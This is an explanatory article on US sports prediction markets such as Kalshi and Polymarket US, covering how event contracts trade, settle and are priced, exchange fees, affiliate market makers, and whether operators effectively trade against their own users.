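# Sports prediction markets and whether exchange operators trade against their own users

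## How a sports event contract is traded and paid out

A sports prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts on the results of games. These are a type of event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The same venues also list contracts on elections, interest rates and the weather, but sports account for most of the trading. The largest venue is Kalshi, which opened as a US exchange for event contracts. Its best-known rival is Polymarket, which began as a cryptocurrency platform.

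Exchange operators say that their customers trade with one another, whereas a bookmaker's customers bet against the bookmaker. But some operators also own, or share an owner with, a firm that trades on the exchange for its own profit. Whether such an operator trades against its own users depends largely on who can take the other side of a trade and how the price is set.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, supervises the exchanges, which US law calls designated contract markets. The CFTC says it alone has authority over their event contracts, but many state gaming authorities dispute this in court.

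### One contract, from listing to payout

An exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's approval by certifying that it complies with the law, a procedure known as self-certification. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. The CFTC can still review a contract after it is listed. It opened such a review in January 2025 for contracts on the winners of sports championships, but the exchange that listed them refused to suspend trading during the review, and the CFTC never acted to stop it.

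Dallas played the New York Giants on the second weekend of September 2026, and Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, counted $113 million of Kalshi trading on the game. Suppose Ann thinks Dallas will win and is willing to pay 52 cents for a Yes contract on a Dallas win. Ben thinks Dallas will not win and is willing to pay 48 cents for a No. Their prices add up to a dollar, so the exchange can match them. If they trade 100 contracts, Ann pays in $52 and Ben pays in $48.

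The $100 goes to the clearinghouse, the body that holds the traders' money and pays out when a contract settles. Because the clearinghouse holds the full amount from the start, Ann does not need to know who Ben is or whether he can pay. The venture capital firm a16z thinks this full collateral requirement is one reason large institutions have been slow to enter the market, since a $100 position ties up $100. In September 2026, Kalshi's clearinghouse asked the CFTC to let a few large traders post less than the full amount on some contracts, as Tupikova reported in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (2026).

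After the game, the exchange declares the result and the clearinghouse pays. If Dallas wins, Ann receives $100 and is $48 ahead, and Ben loses his $48. If Dallas does not win, Ben receives the $100 and is $52 ahead. Before fees, one trader's gain equals the other's loss, and an exchange that only matched them neither gains nor loses from the result. A sportsbook, by contrast, sets the odds and is the other party to every bet.

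Ann doesn't have to wait for the end of the game. Suppose Dallas scores early and somebody bids 70 cents for Yes. Ann can sell her 100 contracts for $70 and keep a gain of $18, whatever happens afterwards. If the buyer is a newcomer, Carla, her $70 goes to Ann and she takes over Ann's claim on the $100. Nothing changes for Ben, who still loses his stake if Yes wins. So traders often buy a position from one person and, if it succeeds, profit at the expense of another. If the other party is Ben, selling his No contracts for 30 cents each, the clearinghouse immediately releases the $100, with $70 going to Ann and $30 to Ben, and the contracts cease to exist. Traders call the number of contracts that still exist the open interest.

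Traders commonly read a price of 52 cents as a 52% chance that Dallas will win. For sports, this is roughly right, at least close to the event. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared the prices of Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025 with the outcomes, and found that sports prices within two days of a contract's close matched how often those outcomes occurred fairly well. More than a month before the close, favourites were priced too low and longshots too high.

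### The order book, makers and takers

Ann and Ben traded through the order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell. An offer to buy No at 48 cents is in effect an offer to sell Yes at 52 cents, so a single list can hold offers for both Yes and No. Just before Ann arrived, the book for the Dallas contract might have looked like this.

| Price of Yes | What the waiting traders want | Contracts, earliest order first |
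|---|---|---|
| 53 cents | To sell Yes (buy No at 47) | 900 |
| 52 cents | To sell Yes (buy No at 48) | Ben 100, then Dev 500 |
| 51 cents | To buy Yes | 400 |
| 50 cents | To buy Yes | 1,200 |

The exchange ranks these offers first by price, so a new buyer of Yes gets the offers at 52 cents before any at 53. Among offers at the same price, the earliest is usually filled first. Ann's order for 100 contracts therefore goes entirely to Ben, and Dev, who offered the same price later, gets nothing. If Ann had wanted 1,000 contracts, she would have bought 600 at 52 cents from Ben and Dev and the remaining 400 at 53 cents, for an average of 52.4 cents.

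A place in the queue can be quite valuable. Dev could get ahead of Ben only by offering a better price. Prices move in whole cents, and buyers are already waiting at the next better price, 51, so Dev would trade immediately on worse terms. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a test bed for automated trading programs, includes the same queue in its replay of Kalshi's order books by placing each new standing order behind the volume already displayed. One of its replays, of a January 2026 game between Buffalo and Jacksonville, contains 111,160 trades in under three days.

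Ben, who posted an offer and waited, is the maker in this trade, and Ann, who accepted it, is the taker. The labels depend on how each person entered the trade, not on whether they bought or sold, or chose Yes or No. If Ann had instead entered an order to buy at 51 cents, it would have joined the book behind the 400 contracts there, and she would have been the maker if someone had later sold to her.

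Anybody may post such an order, which traders call a limit order. But most people who open an app want to trade at once, which they can do only if somebody has already posted a price. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, a survey of the industry for the American Institute for Boys and Men, call this the central operational problem of every exchange. Exchanges solve it with market makers, firms that regularly offer both to buy and to sell and hope to earn the difference between the two prices. Exchanges recruit these firms with lower fees, rebates and faster data connections, and some ask for a commitment in return. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, in force from March 2024, required participants to keep quotes in the order book for designated contracts during specified hours.

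The phrase "users trade with other users" is therefore less informative than it sounds. A professional trading firm is formally a user of the exchange, just as Ann is. Gerlacher and Cohen remark that the party on the other side of an ordinary customer's trade is often a market maker, with more capital, better pricing models and faster access.

### Combined bets

A parlay, which Kalshi calls a combo, is a single contract on several results, each called a "leg". It pays $1 only if every leg happens. An order book does not suit parlays because there are too many combinations for traders to keep standing offers on every one. Ramsey and Gouker counted about 2.16 million combinations on Kalshi over the September weekend of the Dallas game, typically with around six legs each.

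Kalshi and Polymarket US, Polymarket's exchange for American customers, use a request for quote instead. *Polymarket US Fully Launches Parlays* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how this works. The customer picks the legs of a parlay in the app, up to ten on Polymarket US, and the app asks market makers for a price. They must answer within a time limit. The customer then sees only the best offer and can accept or decline it. The whole process takes seconds.

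Market makers have to estimate the chance that all the legs win. If Dallas has a 52% chance of winning, and two teams in unrelated games have chances of 60% and 45%, the chance that all three win is 0.52 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 14%, so a fair price is 14 cents. Multiplying gives the wrong answer when the legs depend on one another. A Dallas win and a strong game by the Dallas quarterback tend to happen together, so their joint chance is higher than the product of the two, and a market maker needs its own model to estimate how much higher.

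With a request for quote, the market maker also names its price after learning which bet the customer wants to make, whereas Ben posted his price in the order book before he knew that Ann existed. The customer has no standing offers for that exact combination to compare the quote against, although multiplying the prices of the separate legs gives a rough guide if the legs are unrelated.

Parlays are mostly longshots, so takers put up much less money than makers. On 20 August 2026, the first day ordinary Polymarket US customers could trade parlays, takers had staked $1.2 million by early evening on parlays with a face value of $8.7 million, or about 14 cents on the dollar. Because the contracts were fully collateralized, makers had to put up the other $7.5 million or so.

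### Fees

An exchange earns its money from fees on trades. Kalshi's general formula is

fee = rate × number of contracts × price × (1 − price)

with the price in dollars and the result rounded up to the next cent. Arora and Malpani gave the rates in early 2026 as 7% for takers and 1.75% for makers, and there is no sign that they have changed since. A guide by River Markets still had both figures in August, and Allium's *Kalshi Fees* had the same taker formula in September. The taker rate is in fact several years old, since Kalshi gave the identical formula in a 2022 filing with the CFTC. The filing also explains where the formula comes from: the fee is a percentage of the buyer's possible profit (1 − price) multiplied by the chance of making it (price).

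For Ann's 100 contracts at 52 cents, the taker fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.52 × 0.48 = $1.7472, which rounds up to $1.75. Ben, as the maker, pays 0.0175 × 100 × 0.52 × 0.48 = $0.4368, or 44 cents, if Kalshi charges makers in that market. Ann has spent $53.75 for a chance at $100, so she comes out ahead in the long run only if teams like Dallas win more than 53.75% of the time. If she sells at 70 cents during the game by accepting a standing bid, she pays a second fee of $1.47, and the two fees reduce her $18 gain to $14.78. The 2022 filing lists no settlement fee, so a trader who holds the contracts until settlement pays only the fee on the original trade.

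The fee per contract is highest at 50 cents and falls as the price moves toward zero or a dollar. A hundred contracts cost 63 cents in taker fees at a price of either 10 or 90 cents. (By Allium's own formula, the fee at 50 cents is 2.8 times this, although Allium puts it at roughly seven times.) As a share of the money staked, however, the fee is highest for longshots. That share is rate × (1 − price), which comes to 6.3% at 10 cents, 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents.

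Some products have their own fee schedules. Until August 2026, Kalshi charged makers nothing on parlays. O'Boyle reports that it then introduced a maker fee at half the taker rate, but exempted parlays on unrelated National Football League results. The new fee may affect smaller market makers more, because the largest generally get rebates or other incentives. For single contracts, the maker formula replaced a flat charge of 0.25 cents per contract, which the trade site InGame pointed out was a quarter of the stake for anyone buying at 1 cent.

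Polymarket US, by contrast, charged takers 0.10% of the price paid and gave makers a rebate at the same rate, according to its *Trading Fee Schedule* as of April 2026. Ann would have paid a fee of about 5 cents on her trade, and Ben would have received a rebate of about the same amount.

### How much people trade

Exchanges report their volume at face value. A contract counts as $1 of volume even if the buyer paid 5 cents for it, and it counts again if the buyer resells it. A sportsbook's "handle" is the money that customers actually stake, counted once. Kalshi's sports contracts alone had a volume of almost $10 billion in March 2026, but Gerlacher and Cohen cite an estimate by the research firm Eilers and Krejcik that all US prediction markets did the equivalent of $2 billion of handle that month.

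The latest monthly trading volume on prediction markets, for October 2026, was a record $123.6 billion at face value, 58% above September. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports this figure from a16z's cryptocurrency arm. Traders paid $22.7 billion for those contracts, or 18 cents per dollar of face value, and the platforms collected $647 million in fees, nearly 3% of what traders paid. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026), which draws on the data site DeFi Rate, puts Kalshi's October volume at $98.15 billion and Polymarket US's at $14.77 billion.

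*Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, puts the combined worldwide volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at $0.8 billion in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. It attributes most of the increase between May and July 2026 to sports.

Sports contracts and combos together made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026, according to data in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Financial and economic contracts made up less than 1%. In Le's data, which run to the end of 2025, the sports share was lower, at 76% (12.7 billion of 16.8 billion contracts). The 85% figure counts every combo, including any with legs outside sports. It also measures face value, so a parlay that cost 2 cents has the same weight as a favourite that cost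 90. On the September weekend of the Dallas game, combos were 61% of Kalshi's volume and single sports contracts were 29%. The combos' share would be much smaller if measured by cash paid.

### The companies and their roles

Four jobs have come up so far or are about to, and different companies can do them.

| Role | What it does | Who fills it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Lists contracts, matches orders, declares results | Kalshi, Polymarket US, Rothera, Crypto.com with OG.com |
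| Clearinghouse | Holds the traders' money and pays the winners | Kalshi's own clearinghouse; for Polymarket, the one it acquired with its US exchange |
| Broker | Brings customers and passes on their orders | Robinhood, among others |
| Market maker | Posts prices and answers requests for quotes | Susquehanna, Jump Trading, Kalshi's in-house trading team, smaller firms and individuals |

Kalshi has held its CFTC designation since November 2020. Polymarket got its licences by buying QCEX, which was licensed as both an exchange and a clearinghouse, in a $112 million deal agreed in July 2025. Customers can trade through either company's app or through a broker.

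Robinhood, the share-trading app, is the most important broker here, and it is changing where it sends its customers' orders. It used to list Kalshi's contracts, and Gerlacher and Cohen cite an estimate by the investment bank Piper Sandler that Robinhood's users supplied 25% to 35% of Kalshi's volume. Kalshi now depends less on Robinhood. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) compares Robinhood's $16.4 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026 with roughly $142 billion at Kalshi. Even if every Robinhood order had gone to Kalshi, they would have made up less than 12% of its volume. Robinhood's finance chief told analysts to expect the vast majority of its orders to go through two other venues by early 2027. One is Rothera, an exchange that Robinhood owns jointly with Susquehanna. The other is Crypto.com with OG.com, in which Robinhood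 has received a 1% stake that can grow to 10% as the two sides do more business.

Kalshi's customers include institutions as well as people using a phone app. Kalshi told Chernikova that 822 institutional accounts had traded on its exchange and that institutions had traded $26.3 billion in October, a figure that excludes market makers and Kalshi's internal accounts.

Some companies fill more than one of the four roles in the table. Kalshi runs an exchange and a clearinghouse, has its own customer app, and employs a trading team, Kalshi Trading, that makes markets on the exchange. Susquehanna is a trading firm that also owns part of Rothera. Robinhood, Rothera's other large owner, now sends its customers' orders there.

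## What it means for an operator to trade against its users

When Ann buys 100 Yes contracts on Dallas for $52, someone else has to put up the other $48 of the $100 payout. In the plainest sense, an operator trades against its users if that person or firm belongs to its corporate group. But people also use the phrase to mean that the operator makes money when users lose, or that it has rigged the market, and they apply it to several different kinds of business.

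| Business | Who takes the other side of Ann's bet | How the operator makes money |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | The bookmaker, every time | It sets the odds and keeps what its customers lose |
| Exchange that only collects fees | A trader with no tie to the exchange | Fees |
| Exchange with an affiliate market maker | Sometimes the affiliate, which offers both to buy and to sell | Fees, plus the affiliate's gains or losses |
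| Exchange whose affiliate takes directional positions | Sometimes the affiliate, which picks the side it thinks is too cheap | Fees, plus the affiliate's gains or losses |
| Broker that part-owns an exchange or a market maker | Whoever is trading at the venue where the broker sends her order | Commissions, plus a share of the exchange's fees or the market maker's gains |

An affiliate here is a company under the same ownership or control as the exchange. When the CFTC proposed new rules on affiliate trading in July 2026, it knew of at least six exchanges that let an affiliate trade for its own account.

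The parties in the table's middle column are not legally Ann's counterparties, except at a bookmaker. Kalshi explains on its website that once two users agree on a trade, each has a contract with the clearinghouse and not with the other. Since Kalshi owns its clearinghouse, a Kalshi company is formally a party to every trade on the exchange. This is harmless in itself, because the clearinghouse's two contracts cancel out and leave it with no financial stake in the game. From here on, "counterparty" means the economic counterparty, the trader whose money moves in the opposite direction to Ann's.

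### One bet in three businesses

If Dallas's true chance of winning is 50%, Ann's 100 contracts are worth $50 on average. She paid $52, so she can expect to lose $2 to whoever sold them. On an exchange with Kalshi's fees, she also pays a taker fee of $1.75. The table leaves out maker fees and the sellers' running costs, and assumes the bookmaker offers odds equivalent to 52 cents.

| Gain or loss | Dallas wins | Dallas does not win | On average |
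|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, at a bookmaker | +$48.00 | −$52.00 | −$2.00 |
| The bookmaker | −$48.00 | +$52.00 | +$2.00 |
| Ann, on either exchange | +$46.25 | −$53.75 | −$3.75 |
| Outside market maker | −$48.00 | +$52.00 | +$2.00 |
| Exchange, when an outside firm sells to Ann | +$1.75 | +$1.75 | +$1.75 |
| Exchange and affiliate together, when the affiliate sells to Ann | −$46.25 | +$53.75 | +$3.75 |

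If Ann pays the same price on both exchanges, her results are the same, even though the seller on one of them is the exchange's affiliate. With the affiliate as seller, the operator's group expects to make $3.75 instead of $1.75, but it loses $46.25 if Dallas wins. An exchange that only collects fees can be indifferent to the result, but this group is better off if Dallas loses, as long as its affiliate still holds the other side of Ann's contracts.

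Maker fees narrow the gap a little. If the exchange charges the seller 44 cents, an outside firm's average gain falls to $1.56 and the exchange's income rises to $2.19. An affiliate pays the same 44 cents, but to its sister company, the exchange, so the group's total is still $3.75. The affiliate also has to pay for staff, data and computers, and tie up $48 until the contract settles or it closes its position.

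Ann does best at the bookmaker, even though the assumed odds are not unusually generous. American bookmakers commonly ask customers to risk $110 to win $100 on an even contest, which is equivalent to a price of 52.4 cents and an average loss of $2.38 on a bet of Ann's size. Ann would do better as a taker on Kalshi only if she could buy the contracts at 50 cents or less. On Polymarket US, which charged a much lower fee in April 2026, she would do slightly better than at the bookmaker if she paid 52 cents. A user's loss depends on the price and the fee, so a business that never bets against its users can still cost them more than one that does.

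### Making markets and betting on the result

An affiliate market maker can profit whichever team wins, although it seems to be gambling on the game if you look at only one bet. Suppose a second customer, Eli, buys 100 No contracts from the same affiliate, also at 52 cents. Ann and Eli have paid $104 between them, and one of them will receive $100, so the affiliate keeps $4 whoever wins. The exchange has also collected $1.75 from each of them, so the group earns $7.50 and no longer has any stake in the result. A bookmaker with equal money on both teams is in much the same position.

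Orders rarely balance. If ten customers buy Dallas for every one who buys against it, a market maker that keeps quoting will end up with a large position against Dallas, whatever it thinks of the team's chances. It can raise its price for Yes to attract sellers, or buy Yes from other traders, but it may not close the whole position before the game ends.

An affiliate that takes directional positions wants its profit to depend on the result. If its model puts Dallas's chance at 45%, it will sell Yes to everyone bidding 51 cents and wait for the result, expecting to make 6 cents on each contract. No one can tell from a single trade whether an affiliate is making a market or betting on the result, because either way it sells Ann the same contract at the same price. You have to look at many trades to see whether the firm keeps offering to buy as well as to sell, and whether it tries to shrink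 its position or build it up.

The CFTC proposes roughly this distinction. It describes a genuine market maker as a firm that has a contractual duty to quote both sides continuously and takes directional positions only in connection with that duty. The agency considered capping the net position that an affiliate could hold at the end of a trading period, but provisionally decided against it, partly because a firm can hold a net position and still be making markets. That seems to describe the business accurately, but it leaves a firm a good deal of room to bet on games while it quotes.

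### The broker's stake

A broker that owns part of an exchange has a different interest from a trading affiliate. According to the CFTC, a broker acts as an agent between its customers and the exchange, whereas a trading affiliate is the counterparty. Suppose Ann's broker owns 40% of an exchange that charges Kalshi's taker fee. The broker's share of her $1.75 fee is 70 cents, whichever team wins. The broker also charges its own fee. In late August 2026, InGame (2026) listed Robinhood's as a flat 2 cents a contract, which would be $2 for Ann.

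This broker has an incentive to send Ann's order to its own exchange, even though it has no reason to hope she loses. If a rival exchange with the same fees offered the contract at 51 cents, Ann would save about a dollar by trading there, and the broker would lose its 70 cents.

If the broker owned 40% of the market maker that sold Ann her contracts, however, it would receive 80 cents of her expected $2 loss and bear 40% of the firm's risk. Co-owning Rothera with Susquehanna doesn't by itself give Robinhood a share of Susquehanna's trading profits. Susquehanna is in a stronger position because it can earn from the exchange's fees as a part-owner and from other traders as a market maker.

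### Counterparty, profit and unfair advantage

Critics who say an operator trades against its users may mean that its corporate group holds the other side of users' contracts, that the group profits from users on average, or that it has an unfair advantage over them. Each claim needs separate evidence because none implies the next.

A counterparty does not always profit. If Dallas's true chance is 55%, whoever sells to Ann at 52 cents loses $3 on average before any maker fee. Market makers often make such trades because the people most eager to accept an offer are those who know it is mispriced, a problem called adverse selection.

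A profit also doesn't have to come from an unfair advantage. The seller may have a better model of how injuries affect a team, or may be willing to wait for a buyer who is in a hurry. *Jannik Sinner is my peer*, an essay by a former paid market maker on Kalshi, argues that "peer-to-peer" describes the structure of a market and not the skill of the people in it. The writer, a good club tennis player, gives himself less than a 1% chance of holding serve against Sinner, one of the world's best players, but both of them would play by the same rules.

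In this context, an advantage is unfair if it comes from running the exchange and other traders cannot get it on the same terms. The CFTC's examples include faster data, a better place in the queue, lower fees and knowledge of other people's orders. An affiliate could have any of these and still lose money by trading badly, so its financial accounts alone can't show whether it received special treatment.

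Some privileges are harder to classify. Davis-Diver, writing in *The American Prospect* in August 2026, found that Kalshi's membership agreement offers market makers a tool that cancels their orders if their connection drops. According to the agreement, such tools may give them "a trading advantage over members who are not market makers". There is a decent case for the tool, since a firm with thousands of standing offers could lose a lot of money in a minute offline. A person with one offer on a phone runs the same risk on a smaller scale but doesn't get the protection. If outside firms can get the tool by accepting the same duties as the affiliate, it favors market makers in general rather than the operator's own firm.

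### Hard cases

Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara told critics in late 2025 that the company's trading affiliate, Kalshi Trading, was "not profitable". According to *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’* (O'Boyle, 2025), she did not say whether this referred to trading alone or also to expenses such as salaries. The affiliate could have won money from other traders and still been unprofitable after paying its staff. Even if it lost money on its trades, it was still the counterparty to the people it traded with.

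The group can also profit from a trade on which its affiliate loses money. If Dallas's true chance is 53%, an affiliate that sells to Ann at 52 cents loses $1 on average, but the exchange collects its $1.75 fee, so the group gains 75 cents at Ann's expense. An operator may therefore have good reason to keep a trading firm that never makes a profit, provided its quotes bring in enough fees.

Lopes Lara also said that Kalshi Trading accounted for less than 6% of market making in sports in November 2025. That is an average, and the share could be much higher in thinly traded contracts, where an affiliate may be the only seller. If the affiliate is the only one offering Yes on Dallas and asks 56 cents instead of 52, Ann's expected loss to it rises from $2 to $6. She can post a lower bid and wait, and anyone can undercut the affiliate, but until someone does, everyone who wants Yes immediately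 has to buy it from the affiliate, much as they would from a bookmaker. The affiliate can charge the higher price without any secret information because it has no competition, though without it Ann might find no offer at all. The CFTC considers the conflict most acute in such a market, because the exchange may depend for its survival on a firm that it is supposed to police.

*Why Kalshi Won’t Pay Winners* (Rose, 2026) takes this further than the facts allow. Rose, a professor of gambling law, cites a Massachusetts judge's finding that Kalshi's affiliate places orders so that both Yes and No are always available, and infers that Kalshi would have to pay winners with its own money. But the affiliate is not the seller in every trade just because it always has an offer in the order book. It loses money only on the contracts it took itself, and the clearinghouse already holds the full payout for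 every contract. Rose also doubts that anyone else would put up 90 cents to get back a dollar, but market makers routinely do so when they sell parlays.

An outside market maker that the exchange pays is a different case because its trading gains and losses are its own, but the form of the payment matters. If the exchange gives the firm 75 cents of Ann's fee, the firm's average gain rises to $2.75, the exchange keeps $1 under either result, and Ann loses $3.75 as before. The exchange remains neutral between Dallas and New York, although it needs the firm to find the business worthwhile. If the exchange instead took half of the firm's trading gains and losses, it would lose $24 on Ann's bet if Dallas won and make $26 if not. It would then be half a counterparty, whether or not it and the firm had a common owner. Kalshi's membership agreement, as Davis-Diver quotes it, provides for discounts,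 rebates and a share of fee revenue, along with unspecified "other monetary benefits". The items it names are payments out of fees, which leave the exchange neutral.

The outside firm may be a bookmaker. Flutter, which owns the sportsbook FanDuel, reported $6 million of revenue from making markets on prediction exchanges in the second quarter of 2026. Its rival DraftKings told investors that it was making markets profitably on three exchanges. So Ann could buy her contracts from a company that would be "the house" if she placed the same bet in its app.

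In that app, however, the company could limit how much she bets. Data in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) show that bookmakers tend to lower the limits of customers who consistently get better odds than those on offer when betting closes, a common measure of skill known as beating the closing line. Customers who do not beat it are more likely to have their limits raised. Bookmakers had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but they restricted about 70% of those to less than a quarter of the normal stake. Most customers' limits stayed the same over the following six months, even if their betting had become much better or worse.

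Restrictions are more common in Britain, where the regulator counted 643,779 restricted accounts out of almost 15 million. InGame reported that nearly 47% of the restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of the others. The regulator accepts restrictions as a way for bookmakers to manage their liabilities, according to SBC News (2025). Massachusetts also still allows them, but since June 2026 bookmakers there must give a limited customer a specific reason within 48 hours, Gaming Intelligence reported.

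For a skilled bettor, whether the operator can limit her stakes matters more than who takes the other side. Suppose Ann buys contracts at 52 cents only when the true chance of winning is 56%. At a bookmaker, she makes an average of $4 per 100 contracts until it limits her to 1% of the normal stake, which cuts her average gain to 4 cents. On an exchange with Kalshi's fees, she averages only $2.25, but she can keep buying as long as anyone will sell to her, and an affiliate of the exchange with an offer in the order book cannot refuse her.

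Parlays are an exception, because a market maker that receives a request for a quote can decline to answer. Matt Kalish, a co-founder of DraftKings, has accused Kalshi of giving market makers its customers' user IDs, which would let them avoid skilled bettors. Chepkova (2026), in *Kalish vs. Kalshi*, calls this the most serious technical allegation in the dispute. If it is true, winning customers could get worse quotes or none, much as they would at a sportsbook.

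### Who is "the house"?

Kalshi advertises that the house always wins, "Unless there is no house." It describes its platform as neutral, with no stake in the outcome, and says that users trade with other participants and not with the platform. This is accurate if "the platform" means the company that runs the exchange, but if it means the corporate group, it is wrong whenever Kalshi Trading is on the other side. The company's FAQ, which Davis-Diver quotes, goes further and says "We don't win when our customers lose," but the group does win when customers lose to Kalshi Trading.

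Kalshi replies that its trading affiliate is a separate company, behind information barriers, and participates just like everyone else. If those barriers work, they are an answer to the charge of unfair advantage, but they do not change who receives the affiliate's trading profits. The CFTC observes that an exchange and its affiliate may share those profits, for instance through a common parent, no matter how carefully the exchange follows its conflict-of-interest procedures.

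Many critics complain more broadly that ordinary users often trade against professionals and should expect to lose. They are right, and this would be true even if Kalshi closed its trading firm. Jason Robins, the chief executive of DraftKings, calls the business "peer-to-Wall Street". The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and mid-May 2026, though it acknowledges that there is technically no house. But the estimate covers trades with every maker on the exchange, from Susquehanna to hobbyists, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to Kalshi's own firm.

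American gambling law defines the house in a way that partly supports the critics. Under the federal rules on tribal casinos, a house takes on all players, collects from all losers and pays all winners. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *All Banking Card Games Fall Within Class III Gaming* (1995) applied this to a form of blackjack in which one of the players acts as the bank and the casino only collects a fee from each player. The commission concluded, contrary to the view of some tribes, that this game had a house, because the other players were playing against a banker with better odds and not against each other. It gave poker as an example of a game without a bank.

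These rules do not govern event contracts, but the comparison is useful because it shows that a market can have a house even if the operator only collects fees. An outside trading firm can fill that role. On a busy contract like Dallas against New York, where users trade with one another and several firms compete, the market is closer to a poker game with some very good players. A class action in Oregon calls Kalshi's markets "indistinguishable from a traditional sportsbook". That is too strong for a busy contract but much closer to the truth where one firm supplies every price, and Kalshi's slogan is least convincing if that firm is Kalshi's own.

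## How a market maker profits from other traders, and what the data show

An exchange's affiliate, like any outside firm that quotes prices, earns the spread, which is the gap between its buying price and its selling price. The affiliate sold Yes to Ann and No to Eli at 52 cents each. Selling No at 52 is equivalent to buying Yes at 48, so the affiliate earned a spread of 4 cents per pair, whoever won. Kalshi's standard maker fee would take a little under half a cent on each trade, leaving about 3.1 cents.

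Busy contracts have thinner spreads. Just before Ann arrived, the best prices for Dallas were 51 and 52 cents, so a completed pair would have brought in 1 cent, and fees would have taken seven-eighths of it. A firm paying the standard fee would need about 8,000 such pairs to make $10. Such small margins help explain why the largest firms want fee discounts and why a maker might need income besides the spread.

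### When the orders come from one side

Suppose a market maker sells 1,000 Yes contracts at 52 cents in the week before the game but can buy only 200 at 48 cents. If Dallas's true chance is 50%, the market maker's position before fees is as follows.

| | Dallas wins | Dallas does not win | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 completed pairs | +$8 | +$8 | +$8 |
| 800 contracts sold and not bought back | −$384 | +$416 | +$16 |
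| Total | −$376 | +$424 | +$24 |

The maker can expect to earn $24, but its actual result will differ by $800 depending on the outcome of one game. It could close the position by buying 800 contracts from another seller at 52 cents, but it would then be a taker. The $14 fee and the $16 it gives up on the price would turn its expected gain of $24 into a loss of $6.

Most market makers seem to hold their positions until the market settles. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined this on Polymarket, where the blockchain records each wallet's holdings. Makers there typically kept their whole position until settlement, and in markets on a single event they kept 92% of positions that long. They did so even where trading was balanced enough for them to exit. Bartlett and O'Hara compare market making to insurance underwriting, and they cite Palumbo (2026),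 who reached the same view in a study of Kalshi's National Football League contracts.

The risk in such a position is concentrated around the game. A contract fairly priced at 50 cents will end at either zero or a dollar, so it still has 50 cents to move whether the result is a week or a minute away. In the days before kKickoff the price may hardly change, and the maker has time to look for sellers. Once the game starts, the whole move happens within about three hours. If the score is tied with two minutes left, nearly all of it happens in those two minutes. A firm that set out to earn the spread but still holds 800 unmatched contracts at that point has the same exposure as someone who bet against Dallas.

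Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, points out that a maker can't hedge this risk by trading the underlying share, as an options dealer does, because a yes/no event has no underlying share. It can try to buy the same contract on another exchange, but makers there are exposed to the same game. Up to March 2026, according to Bartlett and O'Hara, the big equity trading firms Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading stayed out of these markets, partly for lack of a hedge. The institutions that did enter, above all Susquehanna, had a background in sports betting.

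### The break-even spread

In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out what spread a market maker needs when some customers know more than it does. In the simplest version, Dallas has a 50% chance of winning, one trader in ten already knows the result, and the other nine buy or sell at random. The maker cannot tell which traders know the result, and competition from other makers reduces its expected profit to zero.

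If Dallas is going to win, the informed trader always buys and half of the others do. The next order is therefore a purchase with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If Dallas is not going to win, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Dallas wins, given that somebody has just bought Yes, is

(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55

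So a contract that the maker sells is worth 55 cents on average, and the maker has to ask 55 to break even. The same reasoning gives a bid of 45 when traders sell to the maker. Out of ten typical buyers, nine pay 55 cents for a contract worth 50, which earns the maker 45 cents in total. The tenth pays 55 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar, so the maker loses that 45 cents. At the earlier quotes of 48 and 52, the maker would collect 18 cents from the nine and lose 48 to the tenth.

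The market maker in this model earns nothing. Uninformed traders lose 5 cents a contract and informed traders end up with the money, so a customer's loss to a market maker isn't necessarily the market maker's gain. The maker also learns from trades, so after one purchase it estimates Dallas's chance at 55% and moves its quotes to 50 and 60 cents, even though there has been no news.

For any chance *p* and any informed share *a*, the break-even asking price is

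ask = p(1 + a) / [p(1 + a) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

and the bid has the same form with the signs of *a* reversed. With one informed trader in ten and a contract worth 10 cents, this gives a bid of 8.3 and an ask of 12. The spread is smaller in cents than it was at 50, but it has grown from 20% of the contract's value to 36%. Dubach, in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, collected Polymarket's order books for two months and found much wider quoted spreads for low-probability outcomes.

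A trader is more likely to know something that shifts the odds of a football game than to know the result in advance. Suppose one trader in ten has learned whether an injured quarterback will play, and this news moves Dallas's chance of winning from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The break-even quotes are then only 49 and 51 cents. At even odds, the distance from the midpoint to either quote is the share of informed traders multiplied by how far their news moves the price, which here is 10% of 10 cents, or 1 cent.

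By this measure, real spreads are too narrow to protect a maker from takers who know the result. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers on Kalshi paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. At a price of 50 cents, those 3 cents cover the maker's losses only if no more than 6% of takers know the result. The 3-cent figure comes from contracts on companies, individuals and the economy, not from sports.

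### Live games

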